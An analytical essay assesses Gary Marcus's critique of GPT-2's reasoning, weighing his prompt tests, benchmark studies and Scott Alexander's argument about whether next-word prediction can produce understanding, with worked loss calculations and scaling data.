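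He also tried prompts borrowed from the psychologist Frank Keil, who studied whether people think changing a thing's appearance changes what it is. In GPT-2's completions, a raccoon in a skunk costume becomes a skunk, and an airplane painted to look like a dragon becomes a dragon.

GPT-2's medical advice was worse, or at least more alarming. On drinking hydrochloric acid by the bottle, it wrote that "you will probably get sick of it fast". The Next Web's *Why the smartest AI is still dumber than a toddler* (2020) reproduced this example for a general audience within the month. Asked about an anvil dropped on a foot, GPT-2 warned of cramp and recommended doing "these slowly", which is sensible advice about stretching. It had apparently linked the foot to cramp and then to exercise, and its answer did not address the anvil.

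### Smaller towns and simple logic

After GPT-2 did well with Athens and Rome, Marcus tried five places that he presumed appeared less often in its training data. It named the right language for one of them, the Spanish city of Figueres. It gave Creole for Mykonos, English for Hamburg, and Spanish for both Cleveland and Trenton.

The idea behind this test is good. If GPT-2 had learned that people generally speak the language of the country they grew up in, it should be able to apply this to any town it can place in the right country. If it had only learned pairs of words, it should do well only where the pair is common. But the choice of places is odd. Hamburg, the second-largest city in Germany, is hardly obscure. The two American cities are poor tests because Americans don't usually say, in English, that they speak fluent English, as Alexander pointed out about Trenton in 2022. Mykonos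 is therefore the only clean example of what Marcus was looking for.

Marcus tested deduction with arguments like those in an introductory logic textbook. Given that everyone in Springfield loves Susan and that Peter lives in Springfield, GPT-2 produced the conclusion "he didn't even know that Susan was a ghost until tonight". On another run, its conclusion was that Peter obviously had no love for her, followed by an insult. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, its conclusion was that A is bigger than B, which only repeats a premise. On another attempt, the output had a blank where the answer should have been and said that it "can also become a huge hit".

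The continuation with the ghost is reasonable if the prompt is read as the start of a ghost story. GPT-2 had no instruction to treat the Springfield prompt as a logic problem, and most web pages that mention a Peter and a Susan are not logic problems. The run in which Peter has no love for Susan is better evidence for Marcus, because it directly contradicts the premises, which even a good storyteller would have noticed.

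### A score of about 20.6 per cent

Besides these examples, Marcus gives one overall figure for GPT-2, an accuracy of about 20.6 per cent on a pilot benchmark. He had presented the benchmark in *Deep Understanding* (2019), a talk at a December NeurIPS workshop on biological and artificial neural systems. He and his co-author Ernest Davis use "deep understanding" to mean the ability to look at any situation and answer the questions a journalist might ask, such as who did what, where, when and why.

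The dry cleaning and frogs-on-the-log examples both come from this benchmark, and Marcus describes them as typical. He published little else about it. Neither the article nor the February paper gives the number of questions, the rule for scoring answers, or a human score for comparison. If each answer was marked either right or wrong, there must have been at least 34 questions, because seven right out of 34 is the smallest combination that gives 20.6 per cent. With only 34 questions, GPT-2's true rate of correct answers could be anywhere from about 10 to 37 per cent.

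Whatever the exact rate, it was poor for questions this easy. But GPT-2 did get some right, and if the other questions were like these two, with no list of answers to choose from, blind guessing would get almost none right, so GPT-2 was getting something from the stories. A program that reliably found the right category of answer, but had only slight help from the text in choosing within it, would probably get about one in five right.

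### The systematic studies

For firmer evidence, Marcus cites "two recent systematic studies", by Talmor et al. and Sinha et al., and concludes from them that reasoning is "unreliable, at best". The studies are most likely *oLMpics* and *CLUTRR*, both from 2019. They are much more careful than his own tests, but neither tested GPT-2.

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) tested whether programs can work out family relationships from a story. In one example, Frank goes to the park with his father, Brett. Frank then phones his brother, Boyd, and Boyd goes to a baseball game with his son, Jim. The story never states how Brett is related to Jim, but since Frank and Boyd are brothers, Brett is also Boyd's father and therefore Jim's grandfather.

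The researchers produced such puzzles with a program that invented a family tree, chose one relationship to ask about, and worked backward to a set of facts that would prove it. Paid online volunteers wrote 6,016 short passages, each based on a small set of facts, and the program joined these into longer stories. The names were random, so they gave no clues.

All the systems were trained on thousands of stories with two or three facts, or up to four in some runs, and then tested on stories with up to ten. Every system got worse as the stories got longer. On stories of two or three facts, Google's language model BERT scored 37 per cent, and the best system that read the prose, a version of BERT with an extra trained network on top, scored 67 per cent. A network given the family tree instead of prose scored 100 per cent.

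That result partly supports Marcus. But Sinha and colleagues also ran an easier version, in which the test stories used the same wording as the training stories but combined relationships in new ways. The programs that read prose then did about as well as the one that received the family tree. The researchers concluded that the programs had struggled mainly with understanding unfamiliar sentences, and much less with the logic. So Marcus misidentifies the failure when he sums it up as unreliable reasoning. He could fairly answer that turning sentences into a picture of who is related to whom is exactly what he had said GPT-2 couldn't do.

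Crowd workers with limited time scored above 70 per cent on stories of up to three facts but only 40 to 50 per cent on longer ones, while trained people with unlimited time got everything right. These results are consistent with Constantin's argument. Small models still do poorly on the test, though the strongest reasoning models do far better. In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), an open model with 7 billion parameters that reasoned step by step was right on 33.3 per cent of the stories.

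*oLMpics* (Talmor, Elazar and colleagues, 2019) tested five versions of BERT and its Facebook relative RoBERTa on eight kinds of reasoning task. These models learn by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides, whereas GPT-2 sees only the text that comes before. In one task the model had to choose "younger" or "older" to complete a sentence comparing a person of 21 with a person of 35. The largest RoBERTa got 98 per cent of these right without any training on the task. The researchers then put numbers that looked like ages into a sentence about years of birth, where the larger number means the younger person. Accuracy dropped to 12 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. RoBERTa was evidently relying on the numbers and ignoring the sentence around them.

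All the models failed the same four of the eight tasks. Asked which of three people is oldest, they scored between 29 and 33 per cent; guessing would give 33. Talmor and colleagues were cautious about such failures. They had tried several wordings for each task and kept the one that worked best on average, but still warned that a model might fail because of odd wording rather than a lack of skill. Marcus offers no such warning about his own prompts, though he tried some alternative wordings and found them just as unreliable.

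Nobody had yet run GPT-2 on these tasks when Marcus wrote. Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) later tested all four sizes in *Life after BERT*. They put each possible answer into the sentence, added up the log probabilities GPT-2 gave to the words, and took the sentence with the highest total as GPT-2's choice. This avoids the randomness of sampling, which is the main weakness in Marcus's method. The table shows results for the largest GPT-2, without training on the tasks. The human scores come from Talmor.

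| Task | GPT-2 (%) | Always giving the commonest answer (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two people is older | 51.9 | 50.6 | 100 |
| Which of two objects is larger | 52.6 | 50.6 | 100 |
| Whether "not" belongs in a sentence about opposites | 60.6 | 50.2 | 90 |
| What two things are both a type of | 45.8 | 34.0 | 85 |
| Whether something is always, sometimes or never true | 26.6 | 36.1 | 91 |
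| Which of three people is oldest | 34.0 | 34.0 | 100 |

These figures are the best support for Marcus's description of GPT-2, though he didn't run the test. GPT-2 scored close to chance on most of the tasks, and larger versions didn't consistently do better. At comparing two ages, the version with 762 million parameters scored 69.6 per cent, while the largest, with twice as many, scored 51.9. Radford and colleagues, by contrast, had reported scores that rose with size. Lialin and colleagues treat the lack of a trend as anecdotal because they had only four models to compare.

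They also found that scores depended heavily on wording. When they rephrased the opposites task as a question about synonyms, the smallest GPT-2's score rose to 59.6 per cent and the largest's fell to 48.4. Results from a single phrasing, which are mostly what Marcus reports, can therefore make a model look better or worse by ten points or more.

After training on examples of the task, most of the models that Lialin and colleagues tested could pick the oldest of three people with perfect or near-perfect accuracy. So a lack of practice explained some of the failures, as LeCun had argued, and not only failures with numbers themselves, since the task also requires a model to keep three people in order. Sorting things into shared categories stayed difficult even after training.

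### The comparison with ELIZA

Marcus argues that people got carried away with GPT-2, despite its limits, because they fell for the ELIZA effect. ELIZA was a 1966 chatbot that played a therapist and worked almost entirely by matching keywords. If a user mentioned a wife, it asked about relationships. Some users credited it with far more understanding than it had, and Marcus thought GPT-2's admirers were making the same mistake. His example is The Economist's interview with GPT-2, which had seemed remarkably coherent. For every answer the magazine printed, it left out four that were less coherent or less funny.

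This is a convincing account of the audience. It fits Constantin's experience of skimming the samples, and the unicorn story was labeled as having taken ten tries.

Marcus also applies the comparison to the program itself, writing that GPT-2 understood human relationships no more deeply than ELIZA did, that it "just has a larger database", and that "anything that looks like genuine understanding is an illusion". This fits his view that predicting words is not the same as understanding them, but it is hard to reconcile with his own list of GPT-2's strengths. ELIZA asked about relationships because its programmer, Joseph Weizenbaum, had written a rule for doing so, whereas GPT-2 connected Athens with Greek without anyone having written such a rule.

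## Can learning to predict text produce reasoning?

GPT-2's low scores on simple stories don't show whether a much better predictor would reason. Marcus thought better prediction would not produce reasoning, because he saw working out what happened in a story as a different activity from guessing its next word. Alexander used a thought experiment about P ≠ NP to argue that it would.

### A predictor that proves a theorem

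P ≠ NP is the conjecture that for some problems a computer can check a solution quickly but cannot find one quickly. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, compare this to Sudoku, where solving a puzzle can be painstaking but checking a finished one takes seconds. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, "quickly" means that for a problem involving n objects, the time grows no faster than n raised to some fixed power. P is the class of problems a computer can solve this quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check this quickly. Most researchers believe the two classes differ, but as of early December 2026 nobody had published a proof.

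Alexander's argument, from his reply to the machine-learning researcher, runs as follows.

1. Take a program like GPT-2 and give it near-infinite text, including a great many proofs, and near-infinite computing power.
2. Training makes it extremely good at predicting the next step in any proof.
3. The simplest model that can do this probably has the same structure as mathematics itself, or as the brains of mathematicians, which contain a model of mathematics.
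4. Someone types "P ≠ NP" as the prompt.
5. The program predicts the first step of the proof, then the next, and continues until the proof is complete, much as GPT-2 continued its Tolkien story.

Alexander adds that this program would still be a brute-force pattern matcher. He thinks the proof would show that intelligence is also brute-force pattern matching, at a higher level.

He was answering people who thought humans have a deep understanding that no pattern matcher could have. To answer them, he only needs the program to be possible. If it could write the proof, calling it a pattern matcher would not show that it can't reason. Using the story to forecast what GPT-2's successors would do is more ambitious, because each step then has to hold for programs that someone could actually build.

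The argument also assumes that a proof of P ≠ NP exists. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, is 96 per cent confident that P ≠ NP. If P = NP, even a program that mirrored mathematics perfectly could not produce a valid proof of the opposite. P ≠ NP could also be true but impossible to prove from the usual axioms.

### What near-infinite resources hide

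With near-infinite computing power, a program could find the proof without any learning. It could list every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and run each one through a proof checker. If a formal proof exists, the program would eventually reach it. Nobody would call that understanding, and it is hopeless in practice because an alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10 to the power of 1,699 strings of just 1,000 characters. Alexander's predictor is supposed to do something cleverer, but he gives it such large resources that its success would be little evidence of how clever it was.

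Near-infinite text may contain any number of proofs but not the kind of step needed to prove P ≠ NP. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains that such a proof is difficult because it has to rule out every possible fast method, including methods that make no apparent sense. A colleague gave him a deliberately silly example for detecting cliques, which are groups of points in a network that are all linked to one another. The method turns the network into a list of numbers and looks for a certain gap between two numbers whose positions in the list are prime. It doesn't work, but a proof has to exclude it along with infinitely many others, and Fortnow knew of no viable approach.

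So a program that imitated existing proofs might reach a dead end. But familiar methods can go further than experts expect. Aaronson says the AI proofs of a related conjecture, published five months after Fortnow's post, combined some highly nontrivial new steps with diagonalization, which he calls "the oldest trick in the book". This fits fairly well with Alexander's view that originality is a very fine blend of old material.

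### What the training rewards

For a program of realistic size, a lot depends on how much it gains from each thing it learns. Training lowers a quantity called the loss, the average over the whole text of the penalty from the soup example:

L = −(1/N) × [ln p(s₁) + ln p(s₂ | s₁) + … + ln p(s_N | s₁, …, s_{N−1})]

N is the number of tokens in the text, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next.

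To see what this means for reasoning, suppose the text after Marcus's prompt about two trophies and then another is "three", the correct total. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Model | Probability of "three" | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| One that counts | 0.9 | 0.105 |
| One that only expects some small number | 0.2 | 1.609 |

Counting reduces the loss on a single word by about 1.5 nats (the unit for loss measured with natural logarithms), which is a large reduction. But if a word that depends on this kind of counting occurs only once in 100,000 tokens, the average loss falls by just 0.000015 nats. A model with a perplexity of 20 would improve to about 19.9997, and nobody looking at its overall score would notice that it had learned to count.

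Much more ordinary improvements reduce the average loss more. Suppose that one token in 20 is "the", and that a model raises its probability in those places from 0.50 to 0.51 without doing worse anywhere else. The loss falls by only about 0.02 nats at each "the", but the average over all tokens falls by 0.00099, roughly 66 times as much as from learning to count trophies. Training adjusts all of a small model's limited parameters to reduce the same total loss. Fluency, genre and tone affect nearly every word, so we should expect a small model to learn them well before it learns to keep track of trophies. GPT-2 had roughly those strengths and weaknesses.

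The same arithmetic also explains why a larger model might learn to count. In 10 billion tokens of text, the rare word would occur 100,000 times, and counting would reduce the total loss by about 150,000 nats. A larger model has more capacity left for counting after it learns the more common patterns. Counting also helps with recipes, football scores and people's ages, whereas memorizing one sentence about trophies helps only when that sentence recurs. So Alexander was right that prediction rewards reasoning, but the reward per word is small, and the formula doesn't show how large a model has to be before it learns a given skill.

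Alexander had nearly made this point himself. A commenter on *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* proposed using a program like GPT-2 to find documents worth reading, by picking out passages it predicted poorly. Alexander worried that this would confuse "stylistic flair with educational value". He doubted that *The Origin of Species* is any harder to predict, word by word, than the average corporate mission statement. If he was right, the difference between Darwin's reasoning and a company's platitudes may barely affect the average loss, which is the only thing training measures.

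An experiment for The New Yorker fits this account. OpenAI trained the full GPT-2 further on the magazine's nonfiction, and in *The Next Word*, Seabrook (2019) prompted it with the opening of a 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway. The program imitated the magazine's cadences so well that Seabrook at first overlooked a tiny cow and a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. It also gave Hemingway an overcoat "with the body of a ship". A model can learn the magazine's style from every sentence in the archive, but few of those sentences would penalize it for getting the size of a cow wrong. This was a single demonstration with randomly sampled text, so it illustrates the point but doesn't prove it.

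### Does training find the simplest rule?

Alexander's claim that the simplest good predictor would mirror mathematics draws on his post about dreams, where he wrote that a model is good if it predicts true things and is simple. But the loss measures only the predictions, so a model that gives "three" a probability of 0.9 by applying a rule gets the same score as one that does so by remembering thousands of similar sentences.

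A preference for simple rules can still arise indirectly, because a model of limited size can't memorize everything and a compact rule takes up less room. The thought experiment weakens this pressure by making resources nearly unlimited. It partly offsets this by supplying near-infinite text, in which new proofs keep appearing, and memorizing old proofs doesn't help much with new ones. In the limit, the predictor probably needs general rules of some kind, but they may not be the simplest ones, and ordinary training may not find them.

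It is also unclear what "the structure of mathematics" is. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) sketch one possibility, in which mathematics is a vast hypergraph of formal proofs, meaning a network whose links can join more than two points at once. A program with a complete map of this hypergraph could identify every valid step, but at any point in a proof there are endless valid steps that don't help prove the theorem. A mathematician who has shown that x is greater than 2 could correctly add that x is greater than 1, then that x is greater than 0, and never reach the theorem. To predict the next line of a real proof, a program has to pick out the steps that mathematicians find worth taking.

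That makes Alexander's alternative, a model of mathematicians' brains, the more plausible of the two. But no mathematician has proved P ≠ NP, so a program that thought like the best of them might also fail. It might succeed by working longer than they have, or by combining what thousands of specialists know.

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) provide evidence about the rules that training on prediction produces. They reasoned that a program trained to predict the next word should do better when the task is common, when the correct answer is likely text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is likely text. None of this ought to matter for tasks with one definite answer. They tested their prediction on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks, choosing unusual cases where they expected mistakes.

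One task was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is more than 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, but the rule is otherwise the same. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence as "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it incorrectly decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

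The wrong answer is not a random one. It has nine words, like the right answer, and its first four words have the right lengths. GPT-4 had apparently taken some information from the cipher and filled in the rest with plausible English. Other tasks showed similar effects:

| Task for GPT-4 | Common or likely version | Rare or unlikely version |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding a cipher | 51% when the answer is likely text | 13% when it is unlikely text |
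| Putting words in reverse order | 97% when the answer is likely text | 53% when it is unlikely text |
| Translating into Pig Latin, a children's word game | 42% for the most common variant | 23% for a rare variant |

GPT-4 could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. But when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31, a formula with no special use, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also answered 30 when asked to count the letters in a string of 30 and in a string of 29, a number that occurs much less often in text.

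These results are evidence against the idea that training settles on the simplest rule. A single short rule covers every cipher shift, and a program that had fully learned it would perform about as well on a shift of 12 as on a shift of 13. The results do fit the way the loss is averaged, because a task that occurs a hundredth as often contributes about a hundredth as much to the average.

The results also give Alexander some support. Knowing what English usually looks like isn't enough to guess an unlikely sequence of words, so GPT-4 had to do some real decoding to score even 13 per cent, and some real reversing to get more than half of the unlikely sequences right. It seems to have partly learned the rule for each task and mixed it with expectations about what people normally write. This mixture is often useful for predicting text. Marcus had praised GPT-2 for coping with typos, which a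 program does by preferring the likely sentence to the one literally on the page. In one test, GPT-4 had to move the articles in a jumble of words and leave everything else alone, but it also changed "few" to "flew", which would have been a good correction in an ordinary email.

GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models. McCoy and colleagues analyzed only the effects of next-word prediction, although GPT-4 had also had some post-training (further training to make it follow instructions). Their results therefore don't establish a limit on what later programs could do, but they do show that a program can learn a great deal from prediction and still be less reliable on an unfamiliar version of an easy task.

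### What usually follows "P ≠ NP"?

Even a perfect predictor of text might not write a proof when someone types "P ≠ NP". A model's average loss is lowest when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, so a perfect predictor gives the highest probability to the continuation people are most likely to write, even if it is false.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten documents begin with a claim to have proved P ≠ NP. Nine continue with a failed proof and one with a valid proof. For simplicity, treat each continuation as a single choice. A model that gives failed proofs a probability of 0.9 has an average penalty of about 0.33. A model that instead gives the valid proof a probability of 0.9, because it is correct, has an average penalty of about 2.08. Training would push the second model toward the first. The example also overstates the share of valid proofs, since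 every real attempt so far has failed.

The program in Alexander's story could understand mathematics perfectly and still write a bad proof that P ≠ NP, because it would also understand that most people who claim to have solved this problem are wrong. It might not write a proof at all, since "P ≠ NP" could also be the title of a lecture or the first line of a joke.

A better prompt would help. GPT-2 had already matched its style to the word "homework", and a much stronger model might respond to a prompt describing a computer-checked proof. Files described that way usually contain valid mathematics, so a valid proof would become a more likely continuation. But the program would still be predicting a document, and a document about a famous breakthrough might be a novel. A commenter on *Implications of GPT-2* made a related point about the Turing test, that a good language model should be able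 to predict a transcript of one because such a transcript might appear on the internet. The human side of that transcript would contain what a person would plausibly say, including the mistakes.

Still, a predictor may be able to do better than the people it learned from. Suppose a web page gives a very large number, followed by the two prime numbers that multiply to make it. The author may have started with the primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A program reading from left to right sees the product first and has to find the primes, which is so hard that much online encryption relies on the difficulty. To predict this page well, the program would have to do something the author could not do. Predicting text well can therefore require more than human ability, though that doesn't mean a program can achieve it.

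A discussion under *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* came close to a practical way around the problem. A commenter called peterispaikens argued that a program like GPT-2 can't tell its own writing from human writing, because it would already avoid anything it could recognize as wrong. David Speyer replied that the point of P versus NP is that some things are easy to recognize but hard to produce, and asked whether sensible English prose might be one of them. This is debatable for prose, which has no agreed test for sense, but a fairly simple program can check every step of a formal proof.

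Small errors add up over a long proof. If a program gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it has about a 0.7 per cent chance of completing a 500-step proof without a mistake. With a checker, it can throw out a bad step and try again.

OpenAI's GPT-f, a theorem-proving program from 2020, worked this way. According to *The Proof Is in the Network*, its language model trained first on general web text and on technical and mathematical material, then on existing proofs in the formal system Metamath. To prove that A implies B, it might suggest proving that A implies C and then that C implies B. It made up to 32 suggestions at a time, and a search built them into a tree until one branch completed the proof. Metamath also provided labels marking each step correct or incorrect.

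GPT-f partly realizes Alexander's idea, with a language model that learned from text what a promising next step looks like. But his story doesn't include the search or the checker. Later work added much more. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* describes a 2026 proof that took as many as 10,000 AI agents working together and came with a version in the proof-checking language Lean. Alexander could say that these systems still depend on a predictor for their ideas, while Marcus could say that the symbolic checker is just the sort of component he wanted.

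### Sutskever's claim and Marcus's reply

Marcus was answering Sutskever, who had said in a lecture in March 2019 that perfect prediction, given enough data and computing power, would be "the equivalent of understanding". Sutskever qualified the claim when Seabrook asked about it, explaining that he had used the word "understanding" informally and that nobody really knows what it means for a system to understand something. He had meant that a system that predicts well enough "ought to understand", and that one that predicts less well will understand incompletely.

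In The Gradient, Marcus quotes the lecture but not the explanation, and answers that "prediction does not equal understanding". He accepts that people predict words as they read, and that they process "blue" faster after "the sky is" because they expect it. But they also understand words they did not expect. Shakespeare's audience was probably a little surprised when he compared someone to a summer's day, but had no trouble following him. Marcus adds that practically every interesting sentence contains something we didn't predict. He sees comprehension as interpretation, which means working out what happened. A program can predict that the trophies sentence will end in a number without working out how many trophies there are.

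The Shakespeare example doesn't address Sutskever's claim that anything which predicted well enough would understand. It shows the converse, that someone can understand a sentence without having predicted it. Perfect prediction only requires giving each possible word the right probability. In the soup example, even the best possible model can't determine in advance whether the soup will be hot or salty.

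Interpretation also affects later predictions. A reader who has understood the comparison with a summer's day will predict the next lines, about rough winds and the heat of the sun, better than a reader who took it as a remark about the weather. Training also scores a model on those later words, so it can reward the model for making sense of text it failed to predict.

The trophies example is a more serious objection, but it can also be used against Marcus. He is right that predicting that some number comes next takes very little understanding, but predicting the right number is a different task. A program might add two small numbers using a memorized list, since ten possible values for each give only 100 combinations. A story with five such numbers has 100,000 combinations, even before changes to the objects or the wording, and no program could have seen them all. To do consistently well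 on new stories, it would need something inside it that changes when a trophy arrives or leaves, which is close to what Marcus means by a cognitive model. This is the best answer to him, and it suggests that prediction and interpretation are less distinct than he made them.

Marcus still has a good reply. Nobody in 2019 had a program that predicted text "consistently well". A program can lower its loss for a long time by getting the style and the category right, and GPT-2 had evidently done so. The chess-playing version had the same difficulty. A model of the board was useful for predicting moves, but training had not produced a dependable one. Marcus wrote that tracking objects and events over time "lies outside the scope of GPT-2". This was a fair description of the program he tested, but he had less evidence that a program couldn't learn to do it through prediction.

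Seabrook also asked the psychologist Steven Pinker, who raised an objection that better counting would not answer. Pinker describes speaking as a box that takes in a meaning and an intention to communicate and puts out a string of words, and comprehension as a box that does the reverse. On this view, GPT-2 produces words without a meaning it intends to communicate. A program might learn to infer what other writers meant, since this would help it predict their words, but nothing in the loss gives it a reason to communicate anything of its own. That seems right about the training. But a calculator can add correctly without intending to communicate, so the objection is more about communication than reasoning.

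Even Marcus had praised GPT-2's fluency, which conflicts with Pinker's other complaint, that the program doesn't retain the beginning of a sentence and so won't reliably finish it grammatically.

David Ferrucci, who had led the development of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, held a position close to Marcus's. He told Seabrook that machine learning of this kind would not achieve understanding, and that he was betting on hybrids that combined it with systems built on explicit knowledge. Sutskever would not rule out understanding in a network as large as the brain. Seabrook compared GPT-2's one and a half billion parameters with the brain's trillions of connections and thought that computers might match the brain's raw processing capacity in about five years. Ferrucci's and Sutskever's forecasts both depended on what larger networks would turn out to learn, which could not be deduced from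 the definition of prediction.

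## How much do GPT-2's failures prove?

If the definition of prediction couldn't show what larger networks would learn, the evidence had to come from existing networks. Marcus thought GPT-2's mistakes showed that the model had no idea what it was talking about, that more data and computing power would not fix this, and that the empiricist account of the mind had failed a major test. The mistakes are much better evidence about GPT-2 than about its successors or the human mind.

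### Unclear questions

Marcus counted a continuation as wrong when it wasn't the answer he had in mind. But OpenAI had trained GPT-2 to continue text, and the words that usually come next aren't always the answer to a puzzle. Alexander made this point in 2022, in *My Bet*, about the prompt "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent". Marcus wanted "English" and got "Spanish". Alexander would have guessed Spanish too, since a native English speaker from Trenton would have little reason to mention speaking English.

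He ran the prompt on a later version of GPT-3, which also output "Spanish" and then described a proud Latina in law enforcement. Those details fit the language, so the answer probably wasn't an accident. He then changed the prompt to "If someone grew up in Trenton, their first language is most likely", and the program wrote "English".

The new prompt is clearer but also easier. English is a safe guess for the first language of almost anyone in an English text, so a program could pass without any information about where Trenton is. Putting Mykonos into the same sentence would have been a useful check, but Alexander doesn't report trying it.

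The lost-keys prompt took Alexander more work. The speaker leaves some keys in a pub and goes home, and the prompt ends with "My keys are now". Alexander thought the word "now" suggests that the keys have moved. He first reworded the prompt to ask where the keys would be the next morning. The program answered "gone", which he marked as doubtful. He then wrote an explicit question with a space for the answer, and the program placed the keys on the table in the bar. By that point he had also removed "now", the army base and the old mill town, so it is hard to say which change helped. Rewording a question until the right answer appears may uncover real knowledge, but the answer may also just be luck.

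Alexander tested his rewordings of Marcus's prompts on a much stronger program than GPT-2. The results show that some of the prompts were ambiguous, but not that GPT-2 could have answered clearer ones.

People find the prompts ambiguous too. Surge AI, a company that evaluates language models with human raters, gave several of them to its workers. It published five answers each for the prompts about Mykonos, Hamburg and Trenton, and a third of the 15 named something other than the obvious language. One worker answered that the person from Mykonos spoke fluent Dothraki, a language from *Game of Thrones*. Only one of the Trenton answers mentioned Spanish, which gives little support to Alexander's specific guess, though five answers are too few to be strong evidence. Of the ten published answers about the keys, half put them somewhere other than the pub, and none simply said they were still in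 the booth.

A strict marker would have failed many of these people, but their answers make sense as stories. One worker put the keys at the bottom of the ocean and explained that an employee had thrown them there after a fight. GPT-2 had put them on a genie in a tower in England without explaining how they got there. It would have been fairer for Marcus to score the continuations on whether they fitted the story so far than to look for one answer, but GPT-2 would still have done badly.

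Radford and colleagues had met a similar problem in OpenAI's own tests. GPT-2 at first got 52.66 per cent right on LAMBADA, the last-word test, but the researchers found that most of its mistakes were acceptable continuations that couldn't end the sentence. The prompt hadn't indicated that the missing word had to come last. When they filtered out very common words, such as "the", which rarely end a sentence, the same model scored 63.24 per cent.

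Unclear wording can't explain all of GPT-2's failures. Two trophies plus another make three whether the prompt is read as a story or a puzzle. Marcus had also asked directly which language a man from Delphi most likely speaks, and GPT-2's answers included Latin and Coptic Arabic. Alexander later used similar wording to fix the Trenton prompt. Bad luck in sampling also can't explain the near-chance scores that Lialin and colleagues later found.

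### Changing answers

For tasks with right answers, such as reading comprehension and translation, Radford and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Marcus used websites that sampled at random from the model's probabilities. Suppose GPT-2 gave "Greek" a probability of 0.40 in the Delphi prompt and no other language more than 0.20. Greedy decoding would produce the right answer every time, while sampling would produce a wrong one six times in ten. Greedy decoding can also do worse than sampling. If "Latin" had a probability of 0.45, greedy decoding would produce the wrong answer every time.

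Marcus thought the variation itself was the fault. In *The Next Decade in AI*, he sets a goal he calls robust artificial intelligence, a system that applies what it knows systematically and reliably across many problems, as we expect an ordinary adult to do. Someone who has understood that the clothes are at the dry cleaner's doesn't say the second time that they are at his mother's house. In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, from June 2022, Marcus still called instability the core problem. He conceded that a limited number of trials gives only "a pretty good hunch" and that any particular example might not hold up, but he cared about whether the same kind of failure kept turning up.

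That is a sensible standard, but applying it requires failure rates, and his article on GPT-2 gives hardly any. The blog post *GPT-2 sure demos impressively* (2019) quotes the linguist Mark Liberman's October 2019 warning against "evaluation by demonstration", a lesson he thought AI researchers had learned 40 or 50 years earlier. Liberman was writing about the impressive samples in The New Yorker, but his warning also applies to a list of bad samples.

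A simple formula shows how wording and reliability fit together. Suppose a prompt could be the start of either a puzzle or a story:

P(right) = P(puzzle) × P(right | puzzle) + P(story) × P(right | story)

Suppose a program treats the prompt as a puzzle with probability 0.3, and gives the answer Marcus wanted 90 per cent of the time in puzzles and 10 per cent of the time in stories. Its score is 0.27 + 0.07, or 34 per cent. If a clearer prompt raises the probability of "puzzle" to 0.95, the score rises to 86 per cent. A second program can't follow the situation and is right in only 35 per cent of puzzles and, like the first, 10 per cent of stories. It scores about 34 per cent on the clearer prompt. The first program can therefore get a low score because it usually treats an unclear prompt as a story, while the second gets the same score on a clear prompt because it can't follow the situation.

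The overall score matters to anyone who relies on the program, and Marcus was right that GPT-2's was too low. But he also wanted to show that GPT-2 had no model of the situation, and for that he needed to know P(right | puzzle), which can't be determined just from the fact that its answers changed. The scores from Lialin and colleagues suggest that this probability was also low, at least on the tasks they used.

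Alexander also doubted that such mistakes show that a program lacks some special ability. In his second reply to Marcus, *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, he reports putting the same 15 prompts to a five-year-old, who scored 73 per cent against GPT-3's 63, a difference of about one and a half questions. One child's score proves very little, but Alexander's point was that a five-year-old runs the same mental processes as an adult, only less well, and isn't missing a part of the brain.

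Alexander's other example comes from the Soviet psychologist Luria, who told an Uzbek peasant that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and that there is always snow in Novaya Zemlya. When Luria asked what color the bears there were, the man replied that he had seen only black bears and didn't talk about things he hadn't seen. Alexander took this as a sign that people acquire formal reasoning from their culture, on top of weaker abilities. The exchange also shows that a person can decline to treat a question as a logic problem. Marcus could fairly reply that the peasant had a consistent reason for his answer and would probably have given it again the next day.

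### One model and a trend

Even a perfect account of GPT-2's flaws would describe only one model. To predict what larger models would do, Marcus needed some idea of how performance changes with size, but his article doesn't compare models of different sizes. Radford and colleagues made that comparison, and the table gives their results for LAMBADA and for choosing a missing word in a children's book from ten options.

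| Parameters (millions) | LAMBADA (%) | Missing common noun (%) | Missing name (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | 46.0 | 87.7 | 83.4 |
| 345 | 55.5 | 92.4 | 87.1 |
| 762 | 60.1 | 93.5 | 88.0 |
| 1,542 | 63.2 | 93.3 | 89.1 |

The largest model also answered 5.3 times as many factual questions correctly as the smallest. The researchers concluded that small size was a major reason neural networks had done poorly on such questions.

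"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" describes the improvement as log-linear, meaning that each doubling in model size adds about the same amount to the score. On LAMBADA, however, the gain per doubling shrank from about 6.1 points between the two smallest models to 4.1 and then 3.1. If the last rate continued, the score would reach 100 per cent after 12 more doublings, at around 6 trillion parameters. If the rate kept falling, the score might never reach 100. Four models are too few to show which forecast is right. LAMBADA is also very different from Marcus's question about frogs on a log, and on tasks closer to his, the four sizes of GPT-2 later showed no steady improvement. The results therefore gave Alexander some grounds for optimism, but only about certain skills.

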